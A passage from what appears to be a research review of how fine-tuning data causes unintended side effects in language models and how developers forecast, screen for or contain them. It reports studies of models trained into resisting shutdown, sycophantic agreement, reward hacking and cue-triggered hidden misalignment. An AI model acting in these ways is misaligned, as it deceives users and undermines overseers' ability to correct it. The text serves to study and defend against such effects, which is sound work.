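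The prompt-based version also predicted some odd side effects, including flattery in answers to speculative physics questions and links, almost always invented, in answers on sensitive topics. Both increased after DPO. A person would still have had to pick them out from a long ranking of features, many of which concern formatting or tone.

### Forecasting a named failure

Language models can also make forecasts by reading the data. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, built a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions to test this. Each question names a model, a dataset and a type of failure, such as deception or flattery, and asks for the probability that fine-tuning the model on the dataset would make the failure more common.

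The benchmark covers 17 models, 16 types of failure and 32 datasets. Ten of the datasets contain responses written to show one failure in one subject, six contain harmless questions and answers, and 16 come from real fine-tuning data, most of them with bad examples mixed in. To find out which failures emerged, the researchers fine-tuned the models and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions for each failure. In one question, a user wants to put all their savings into high-risk investments, and the misaligned option praises the idea. The researchers counted a failure only if its increase was statistically significant and larger than the drift caused by harmless fine-tuning.

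The test used the five most capable models and datasets that the forecasting systems had not trained on. Failures emerged in about 22% of cases. When prompted directly, 17 frontier models were poor at predicting which cases these would be, with AUCs from 0.48 to 0.65. Models asked to forecast their own behavior scored 0.448, slightly worse than chance. But the models being tested were also weaker forecasters in general, so this result isn't good evidence that models lack insight into their own training.

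The researchers' own system breaks the problem into four numbers:

- how often this type of failure emerged in earlier training runs
- how coherently the data pushes a model toward this failure, according to a language model that searches the dataset
- how strongly the data pushes toward any failure, which is the highest such score across all 16 types
- how often the target model already chooses the misaligned answers before training

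A logistic regression fitted to the results for weaker models combines these into a probability. The table also gives the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the failure emerged, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. Inkling is an open model.

| Forecasting method | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling, prompted directly | 0.553 | 0.190 |
| Inkling, fine-tuned on earlier outcomes | 0.682 | 0.165 |
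| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the four numbers | 0.785 | 0.206 |
| Logistic regression on the four numbers | 0.801 | 0.134 |

Always predicting 22% would give a Brier score of 0.22 × 0.78 ≈ 0.17. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases well, but its probabilities were less accurate than this constant guess. The logistic regression improved modestly on the constant guess, reducing the error by about a fifth.

The 426 test questions cover only five or six datasets for each combination of model and failure, so one unusual dataset could noticeably change the result. But the AUC stayed near 0.80 when Chen and colleagues split the models and datasets at random instead.

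The regression relied almost entirely on one of the two scores based on reading the data, the score for any failure, which correlated at 0.79 with the number of failures that emerged. Much of the system's success probably comes from detecting data that is generally bad for a model and using how common each failure is, rather than from linking a dataset to one particular failure. This is consistent with emergent misalignment, where narrow bad data has broad effects, but this approach would be less helpful for predicting a quirk like the goblins in GPT-5.

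Multiple-choice answers are also only an indirect measure of how a model behaves in conversation. When the researchers used the forecasts to remove examples from ordinary chat data, the retrained models usually did better on the multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear. The benchmark covers only supervised fine-tuning on about 1,000 examples.

### Naming the behavior that will change

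In the forecasting benchmark, forecasters are told which failure to look for, and they could find the bad responses in the bad datasets by reading carefully. Ye and colleagues removed both advantages in DSSE-1, a collection of 6,575 datasets that they released in November 2026. They found the datasets by automated search, and each has about 150 examples that look unrelated to the behavior they cause. The eight target behaviors include resisting shutdown, answering as if from the nineteenth century, recommending academic careers and becoming distressed when criticized. One dataset consists of everyday questions and answers, but the model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

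Twenty-five machine-learning researchers tried to predict such effects, and 21 of them passed an attention check. Each read eight of the 64 datasets, plus one for the check, and chose which of the eight behaviors each dataset would cause. They spent a median of 2.6 minutes per dataset. GPT-5.6 Sol answered the same question about all 64.

| What counts as correct | Random guessing (%) | Researchers (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) |
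|---|---|---|---|
| Only the target behavior | 12.5 | 21 | 57 |
| Any of the eight behaviors that the dataset causes | 50 | 63 | 86 |

Ye and colleagues originally planned to count a prediction as correct only if it named the target behavior. After the study, they found that many datasets cause several behaviors at once. If a dataset meant to make a model recommend academic careers also makes it resist shutdown, the answer "resisting shutdown" would be wrong under the original rule, even though it correctly predicts a side effect.

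Under the broader rule, by contrast, a person who always answered "resisting shutdown" without reading anything would be right about 67% of the time, because about that share of the datasets in the study made the model resist shutdown. That is slightly better than the researchers did. It also affects the result for GPT-5.6 Sol, because most of its correct answers beyond the target behavior were "resisting shutdown". Ye and colleagues think the behavior is so common because fine-tuning makes the model more willing to engage with questions about shutdown, which it had often answered with disclaimers or stock refusals.

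The strict rule is therefore the better measure of whether a forecaster can link a particular dataset to a particular effect. Under that rule, the researchers got about 10% of the way from chance to a perfect score, and GPT-5.6 Sol got about 51%. Under the broader rule, the figures are 26% and 72%. The researchers' strict-rule accuracy of 21% is about 2.7 standard errors above chance if their 168 answers are treated as independent. The answers weren't fully independent, because each person gave eight. The researchers probably have some ability to predict side effects, but not much. Their accuracy rose with their stated confidence, so they also had some sense of when they were guessing.

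A multiple-choice test is easier than the task developers face, because developers don't have a list of eight behaviors to choose from. Ye and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.8 read each dataset in the collection and suggest up to four side effects in its own words. Another copy of the model compared these suggestions with the target behavior. The best suggestion matched fully for 19% of the datasets and partly for 37%. The match was weak or ambiguous for another 25%, and nothing matched for the remaining 19%.

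### Why larger models were not reliably better

Three versions of GPT-5.6 took the multiple-choice test on the whole collection. On 20% of the datasets, all three chose the wrong behavior, compared with about 67% for three random guesses. The most expensive version, Sol, was the most accurate on datasets from some of the search methods, but cheaper versions did better on others. Ye and colleagues use price as a rough guide to size because OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of these models.

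They don't explain the pattern, but their other results suggest two possible reasons. One is that the meaning of the text may contain only part of the information needed to predict a side effect. If the effect depends on small statistical patterns and on how one model's gradients overlap, understanding the text better won't reveal it. The datasets that the auditors found hardest were also less likely to affect other models. Of the datasets for which all three versions of GPT-5.6 identified the behavior, 84% caused it in all five of the other models tested, compared with 53% of those for which none identified it.

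The other reason is that some of the correct answers change when the model is retrained. For a later release with 18 behaviors, Ye and colleagues retrained a model on each of 540 datasets. Only 66% of the datasets passed the test for their target behavior again, although the scores in the two runs had a correlation of 0.96. Most of those that failed had barely passed the first time. The effects are often small, with typical scores of about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, so random variation in training, which no forecaster can predict from the data, can determine whether a behavior counts as present.

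### Does the effect belong to the data or to the model?

Side effects can be predicted from the data alone only if the same data affects different models in similar ways. Ye and colleagues found their datasets by testing them on a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. They then trained three larger Qwen3 models and two small Llama models on each dataset. The side effect appeared in all five models in 72% of cases, and in the largest, which has 14 billion parameters, in 82%. Ye and colleagues conclude that the effects are largely properties of the data.

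The 72% may be somewhat too high. A dataset counted as affecting a model if the behavior became more common than in the original model, but the researchers later found that fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data also made some behaviors more common. Their later release therefore requires a dataset to have a clearly stronger effect than random samples of ordinary data. The share also varied by behavior, from 85% for the nineteenth-century persona to 55% for a behavior involving drunk driving.

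*Alignment Forecasting* also supports the view that data matters most, because the training dataset explained more of the variation in outcomes than the model or the failure being measured. Other results show that the model can matter a lot too. Schreiber and Goldstein found that training on insecure code had a consistent effect in only two of 12 open models, and Paulo and colleagues found that the most influential examples of bad advice differed between models.

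The clearest evidence that the training data alone isn't enough to predict side effects comes from *Behavioral Couplings* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers deliberately linked two unrelated behaviors in a model, then tested whether training on one would bring out the other. They first trained the model on 1,000 documents about a fictional character, mixed with ordinary web text. One such character, Ducky, explains science in the style of a rubber duck and also discourages people from having human friends. The documents described the character but didn't train the model to answer questions as the character would.

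The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 questions and answers that showed only the rubber-duck style. The resulting model began urging users to let their friendships drift away. The table shows how often a 9-billion-weight Qwen3.5 model produced the behavior missing from its fine-tuning data, for Ducky and two other characters.

| Training | Responses with the other behavior (%) |
|---|---|
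| Documents only | 0 |
| Fine-tuning only | 0 |
| Documents, then fine-tuning on one of the character's two behaviors | 49 to 93 |
| Documents, then fine-tuning on a similar behavior that the documents don't describe | 0 to 10 |

The same fine-tuning data had no such side effect on one model and a strong one on another. Someone who read only the science questions and answers couldn't tell the two cases apart. Testing the model before fine-tuning wouldn't necessarily help either, because the hidden behavior never appeared in the tests after training on the documents alone. The last row of the table shows that trying out a different fine-tuning dataset could also miss it.

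Hahm and colleagues also found that such links can form chains. They added documents about a second character, who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. No document mentioned both the rubber-duck style and whisky. But after fine-tuning on the rubber-duck style alone, the model recommended whisky in 64% of its responses to questions designed to bring this out. The figures for the other two characters were 71% and 100%. Searching the earlier training data for documents that mention both behaviors would therefore find nothing.

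These links were artificial, and they were strong because 1,000 documents repeated each one. The researchers also tested each behavior with only ten questions. Links in ordinary training data are probably weaker and less clear-cut. They may also be similar across most models, because developers train on similar web text. That would reconcile this experiment with the 72% figure, since a dataset could have the same side effect on many models if they had already learned the same links.

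If so, a good forecast needs access to the model as well as the data. Projection difference meets this requirement because it uses the activations of the model that the developer plans to train. Chen and colleagues mention a related method, by another group, that averages a model's internal representations of the candidate data and adds the average to the model's activations while it answers other prompts. Neither method works if the developer can't access the model's activations.

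Hahm and colleagues' results also suggest a simpler check that needs no access to activations. Before fine-tuning a model, a developer could instruct it to act as the fine-tuning would make it act, and look for other changes in its behavior. When Hahm and colleagues used a system prompt to tell the model to show one of a character's behaviors, the character's other behavior appeared in 45% to 56% of responses, depending on the character. It never appeared when they gave the same instructions to a model that hadn't trained on the documents. The test questions would still have to be ones that could reveal the hidden behavior, and Hahm and colleagues already knew which behavior to look for when they wrote theirs.

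## How can developers screen out or contain side effects?

Developers can screen the data before fine-tuning, change how the model trains on it, and test the result before release. Screening works best when a small, recognizable part of the data causes the problem. Some training methods help even if nobody knows which examples are risky, but the misbehavior can return when a prompt resembles the training data.

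### The cost of scoring the data

At the speeds that Kowal and colleagues measured, scoring a million examples on the same hardware would take about 16 hours with the simplest activation score, 39 hours with projection difference and 13 days with influence functions, not counting the Hessian calculation.

Developers could also use the simplest score as a first pass, then run influence functions on only the 10,000 examples it ranked highest, which would take about three more hours. But this would miss any risky example outside those 10,000, and on flawed mathematics the simplest score sometimes found none of the harmful examples.

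Goodfire reports that ranking about 378,000 preference pairs cost roughly $30 with its activation-based method, $320 with a gradient-based method and $500 with a language model judge. Rosser and Lee spent more time and money retraining the model to test the scores than computing them.

### Ten thousand false alarms

Suppose 100 examples in a million are risky. A filter that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others gives

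correct flags = 0.95 × 100 = 95

false alarms = 0.01 × 999,900 ≈ 10,000

Fewer than one flagged example in 100 is risky. Checking every flagged example for one minute would take a person about 168 hours.

A filter that does well on a test set can still produce mostly false alarms when risky examples are rare. In Rosser and Lee's test, where half of the data was bad, a language model judge eliminated misalignment. It caught 97.3% of the risky examples and wrongly removed 2.7% of the others. With 100 risky examples in a million, the same error rates would produce 97 correct flags and about 27,000 false alarms.

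The simplest response is to drop everything the filter flags. But the false alarms probably aren't a random sample, so losing even 1% of the data could matter. A filter for malice is likely to flag crime fiction, and one for dangerous advice is likely to flag good medical advice. If 20,000 examples teach a skill and half of the 10,000 false alarms are among them, dropping those removes a quarter of the examples for that skill.

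The measured losses from removing training data vary. Removing 30,000 preference pairs did not lower the scores of Goodfire's model in mathematics or instruction following, or make it refuse more harmless requests. But Claude Opus 4.8 negotiated worse deals than its predecessor after Anthropic left out business training, and the CHES filter that preserved refusals discarded 95% of the preference pairs. After removing data, developers therefore need to test the skills the data was meant to teach as well as the side effect.

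Swapping the labels of flagged preference pairs worked better for Goodfire than dropping the pairs, but it makes sense only when most flags are right, because each mistaken swap trains the model toward the worse response. With 95 correct flags and 10,000 false alarms, swapping would reverse about 100 correct pairs for every faulty one it fixed.

Rewriting an example can keep what it teaches, as with the intermediate steps that made invented texts less surprising, but it doesn't always remove the unwanted behavior. After Rosser and Lee deleted every bold marker from their training data, the retrained model still used bold in just as many answers, probably because it had learned to do so before fine-tuning.

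Developers can also add balancing examples, which requires knowing the risky pattern but not finding every case of it. Tülu 3, for instance, wrongly rejected fewer true statements about inventors when its data also included examples of accepting true statements. This is probably the safest choice when a filter has many false alarms, because it removes no useful examples.

### A side effect that no single example shows

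Filters that score examples one at a time miss some harmful data. A side effect can also arise by accident from data in which no example looks wrong. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found this in the preference data for Olmo 3, in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They asked models factual questions and then objected to the correct answers. The 7-billion-weight model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterward.

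Only 11 of the dataset's roughly 260,000 pairs show a user correcting a fact, and the model never wrongly gives in. Comparing all the preferred and rejected responses, as *Anatomy of Post-Training* does, can reveal differences too small to see in one pair. But in this dataset the preferred responses agreed with the user slightly less often than the rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%), so counting agreement would have led to the wrong forecast. Removing the 60,000 pairs that Goodfire's method ranked highest did not reduce the flattery.

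The cause was which models wrote the responses. In about half of the data, a large Qwen3 model wrote every preferred response and a very small one wrote every rejected response. The large model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one. When Blank and colleagues trained a model on this half alone, it gave in at a rate of 35%, and when they swapped the labels, the rate was 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of writers, the log ratio of the two writers' rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate.

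A developer could test the models that write the training data, which takes much less work than scoring every example. Drawing responses from a pool of 23 models and having a judge choose between them caused less than half the increase in flattery. The evidence covers only fine-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one kind of flattery.

Removing data would be a poor remedy in this case. About 75,000 randomly chosen pairs were enough to produce the full effect, so a developer could discard more than 70% of the dataset at random without weakening the effect. With smaller samples, flattery and the intended preferences weakened together.

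### Asking for the bad behavior during training

In inoculation prompting, the developer leaves the training responses unchanged but adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behavior, then removes the instruction after training. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English once the instruction was removed, though still often in capitals.

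The size of the model's error may explain this. Suppose the model gives a Spanish opening a probability of 1% without the instruction and 95% with it. The error shrinks from −0.99 to −0.05, so the push toward Spanish is about a twentieth as strong. The push toward capitals stays about the same because the instruction doesn't mention them.

The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, including insecure code, and the models still learned the narrow behavior in each. The wording mattered, since an instruction saying that the model's code often contains subtle errors worked but a similar one that didn't mention errors did not. In the language experiment, inoculating against Spanish also made GPT-4.1 worse at learning to write in capital letters.

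A second paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), by Wichers and colleagues, found that instructions work better if they bring out the unwanted behavior more strongly before training. A developer can therefore compare many candidate instructions without training a model on each one. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), by Riché, Tan and colleagues, reports that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's reward-hacking study.

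### When inoculation fails or leaks

Inoculation prompting is unreliable if the model won't or can't show the behavior on request. Riché and colleagues tested it with hate speech that a safety-trained model refused to write, a cipher the model couldn't yet use, and flattery in a model without instruction training. It was among the weakest methods in these tests.

Their alternative replaces the instruction with a set of LoRA matrices. They first train these matrices on the unwanted trait alone, then freeze them and keep them attached while a second set learns the task. Only the second set stays in the finished model. The method suppressed the unwanted trait in all three tests. Across nine setups, it also gave the best observed trade-offs between suppressing the unwanted trait and keeping the wanted one, but the results were too uncertain to establish how much better it was.

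Inoculated behavior can also return. *Conditional misalignment* describes models trained on 90 answers that match Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. Without inoculation, the models gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time when the question used the format of those 90 examples. Most models inoculated with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" almost never did so without that instruction, but did so nearly 100% of the time with it. Even telling them never to adopt an unexpected character often brought the persona back.

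The leak depends on the inoculation instruction and on which model wrote the training responses. A different inoculation instruction suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar instructions revived it. In an experiment with deliberately wrong trivia answers, repeating the inoculation instruction made 11.6% of GPT-4.1's answers misaligned after training on its own responses, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's. Reinforcement learning also uses the model's own responses, so inoculation may leak less there.

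Part of the method's apparent success may come from the change of prompt itself. According to *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, even an arbitrary fixed instruction can make what a model learns, including traits the developer wants, depend on that instruction. Varying the wording sometimes recovered the wanted traits but often weakened the suppression of unwanted ones.

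Attempts to stop the leaks have had mixed results in 2026:

- *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds the instruction to only part of the data. The unwanted trait leaked less than with ordinary inoculation in all 36 comparisons, and the difference was clear in 33.
- *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses instructions built around an invented word. Prompts that resembled these instructions still raised misalignment from 0.21 to as much as 0.51.
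- *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) uses a learned label that ordinary typed text can't reproduce. It leaked less on several tasks but failed on two, and in one of those the models agreed with wrong answers more often than after another form of inoculation.

### Other changes to the training

Preventive steering works in a similar way but doesn't need an instruction. The developer adds a persona vector for the unwanted trait to the model's activations during training and removes it afterward. Because the vector already supplies the trait, the training data pushes the weights toward it less strongly. Concept ablation does the reverse, removing the trait's direction *v* so that training can't use it to reduce the loss:

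with steering: activation + α × *v*

with ablation: activation − (*v* · activation) × *v*

If the activation is (3, 4), *v* is (1, 0) and the steering strength α is 5, steering gives (8, 4) and ablation gives (0, 4).

A third method adds a penalty for drifting from the original model:

total loss = loss on the example + λ × KL divergence from the original model

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The fourth method is to mix in good examples. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, select these by comparing the original model with models they have deliberately misaligned on other datasets:

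score = (loss in misaligned models − loss in original model) ÷ loss in original model

A response with a loss of 1.0 in the original model and 1.5 in the misaligned ones scores 0.5, while one with losses of 1.0 and 1.1 scores 0.1. The first should do more to counter misalignment, since the misaligned models assign it a much lower probability than the original model does. Many of the top-scoring responses were refusals, which the researchers left out because refusals made the model's answers less coherent.

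### What the methods cost

Kaczér and colleagues compared most of these methods on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They fine-tuned it on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice. They also tested whether it could learn harmless tasks, such as arithmetic with the meanings of the plus, minus, times and division symbols swapped. They used a 3-billion-parameter model for reinforcement learning on mathematics.

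The first two columns of figures in the table are averages over the four bad datasets. The second shows how often the model gave bad answers in the subject it trained on, relative to ordinary fine-tuning. These answers are undesirable, but their frequency indicates whether the method still lets the model learn its training data.

| Method | Reduction in misaligned answers to general questions (%) | Bad answers in the trained subject (ordinary fine-tuning = 100) | Swapped arithmetic, accuracy (%) | Mathematics after reinforcement learning, accuracy (%) |
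|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0 | 100 | 34 | 91 |
| Inoculation prompting | 42 | 93 | 36 | 91 |
| Preventive steering | 97 | 53 | 35 | 38 |
| Penalty on drift | 92 | 49 | 0.3 | 88 |
| 5% random good data | 87 | 99 | 34 | 91 |
| 5% selected good data | 94 | 102 | 36 | not tested |

Selected good data gave the best overall result and required about 5% more training plus one round of scoring. Except in the mathematics column, each result comes from a single run per dataset or task, so small differences are weak evidence. Inoculation worked better in a larger model with 32 billion weights. A related penalty on changes in activations, rather than output, had almost no effect on misalignment.

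The drift penalty prevented the model from learning the swapped arithmetic because it applied to the training examples, where the correct answers contradict what the model had already learned. It did no harm on questions in Faroese, a language the model barely knew (45% correct, compared with 42% after ordinary fine-tuning). Steering was harmful in reinforcement learning, probably because the added vector distorts the attempts the model has to write. Even at a fifth of the strength, it left accuracy at 66%, the same as before training.

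Riché and colleagues tested the drift penalty on ordinary text unrelated to the task. It was the worst method on average across their nine setups, in which they wanted one trait to spread and another not to. In one setup, the model was trained on dangerous sports advice and was supposed to learn to answer everything in French without becoming misaligned. A drift penalty discourages both changes. They argue that tests like Kaczér and colleagues', which reward a model for keeping its new behavior narrow, favor methods that limit all generalization.

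Kaczér and colleagues did not include concept ablation in their comparison. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) report in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* that it reduced misaligned answers tenfold without hurting performance on the training task. In Riché and colleagues' tests, it did worse on average than inoculation or steering. Ablation and steering both require a direction for the unwanted trait, so neither helps with a side effect nobody has thought of. Undoing the largest weight changes after training needs no such direction, but the evidence for it comes mainly from invented texts.

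Mixing in good data can also leave misalignment that appears only with certain cues. *Conditional misalignment* describes a GPT-4o model trained on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Kaczér and colleagues did not test for cues like these in their advice datasets, so their figures may overstate how much misalignment the good data removed.

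### Pilot runs

A developer can fine-tune a small version of the model, or train on a sample of the data, before the full run. Rosser and Lee used 1% of the Olmo 3 data for reasoning models and trained only LoRA matrices. The resulting model learned the required output format almost perfectly, but it gave usable answers only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published model. A pilot this rough could easily give a misleading estimate of how often the fully trained model would show a behavior.

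Small samples can also miss rare examples. If 100 examples in a million are risky, a random 1% sample contains one on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. Side effects that build up over many examples are just as easy to miss. The flattery in Olmo 3 needed about 75,000 pairs to reach full strength, and insecure code usually makes open models misaligned only after they have nearly finished learning the task. A pilot run that shows no side effects is therefore weak evidence that the full run will have none, although a pilot that shows a problem is a good reason to stop.

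### Tests before and after training

Running a wide range of prompts on the model before and after fine-tuning can reveal unexpected changes. The usual tests are too narrow for this. In *Conditional misalignment*, a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 good conversations gave misaligned answers to only about 0.1% of standard questions, and it did about as well as the original model on a test of truthfulness. When a system prompt asked for answers in a Python template, models trained this way gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time on average, about ten times their standard rate, and most of those answers came from a few questions.

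Adding cues from the training data to the test prompts is an easy improvement and can expose problems in datasets that seemed safe. GPT-4.1 had appeared unaffected by fine-tuning on insecure code that users requested for teaching, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the test questions also mentioned preparing materials for a class. In the same test, only 0.3% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned. Developers have to guess which cues matter, and no set of prompts can cover them all.

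### Comparing the models' internal features

Comparing activations may reveal changes that a developer didn't think to test for. Goodfire ran random user prompts through OLMo 2 before and after preference training. It then grouped the changes in the model's responses with the training pairs that pointed in the same direction. One group consisted of harmful requests that the model had begun to answer. Goodfire doesn't claim that this method alone would have found the fault with formatting instructions.

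Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving Your MNEME*, automate more of the work and don't need the fine-tuning data. Their method, MNEME, has four steps:

1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on about 200 million tokens of general text or conversations.
2. Train a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns one set of features for both models.
3. Measure how much stronger or weaker each feature has become.
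4. Have a language model describe the changed features and sort them into subjects.

The researchers first tested MNEME on models from which they had removed knowledge about dangerous weapons. It was 92% to 98% accurate at identifying which other subjects the models had become worse at, compared with 47% for random guessing. It did less well on emergent misalignment from insecure code, where random guessing was about 50% accurate. The paper's introduction gives MNEME's accuracy on this test as 50%, but the results table gives 68%.

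The method examines only one layer, and a stronger feature doesn't necessarily change what the model writes. It would also probably miss misbehavior that depends on a rare cue, because general text seldom contains the cue, so the relevant features would stay inactive in both models.
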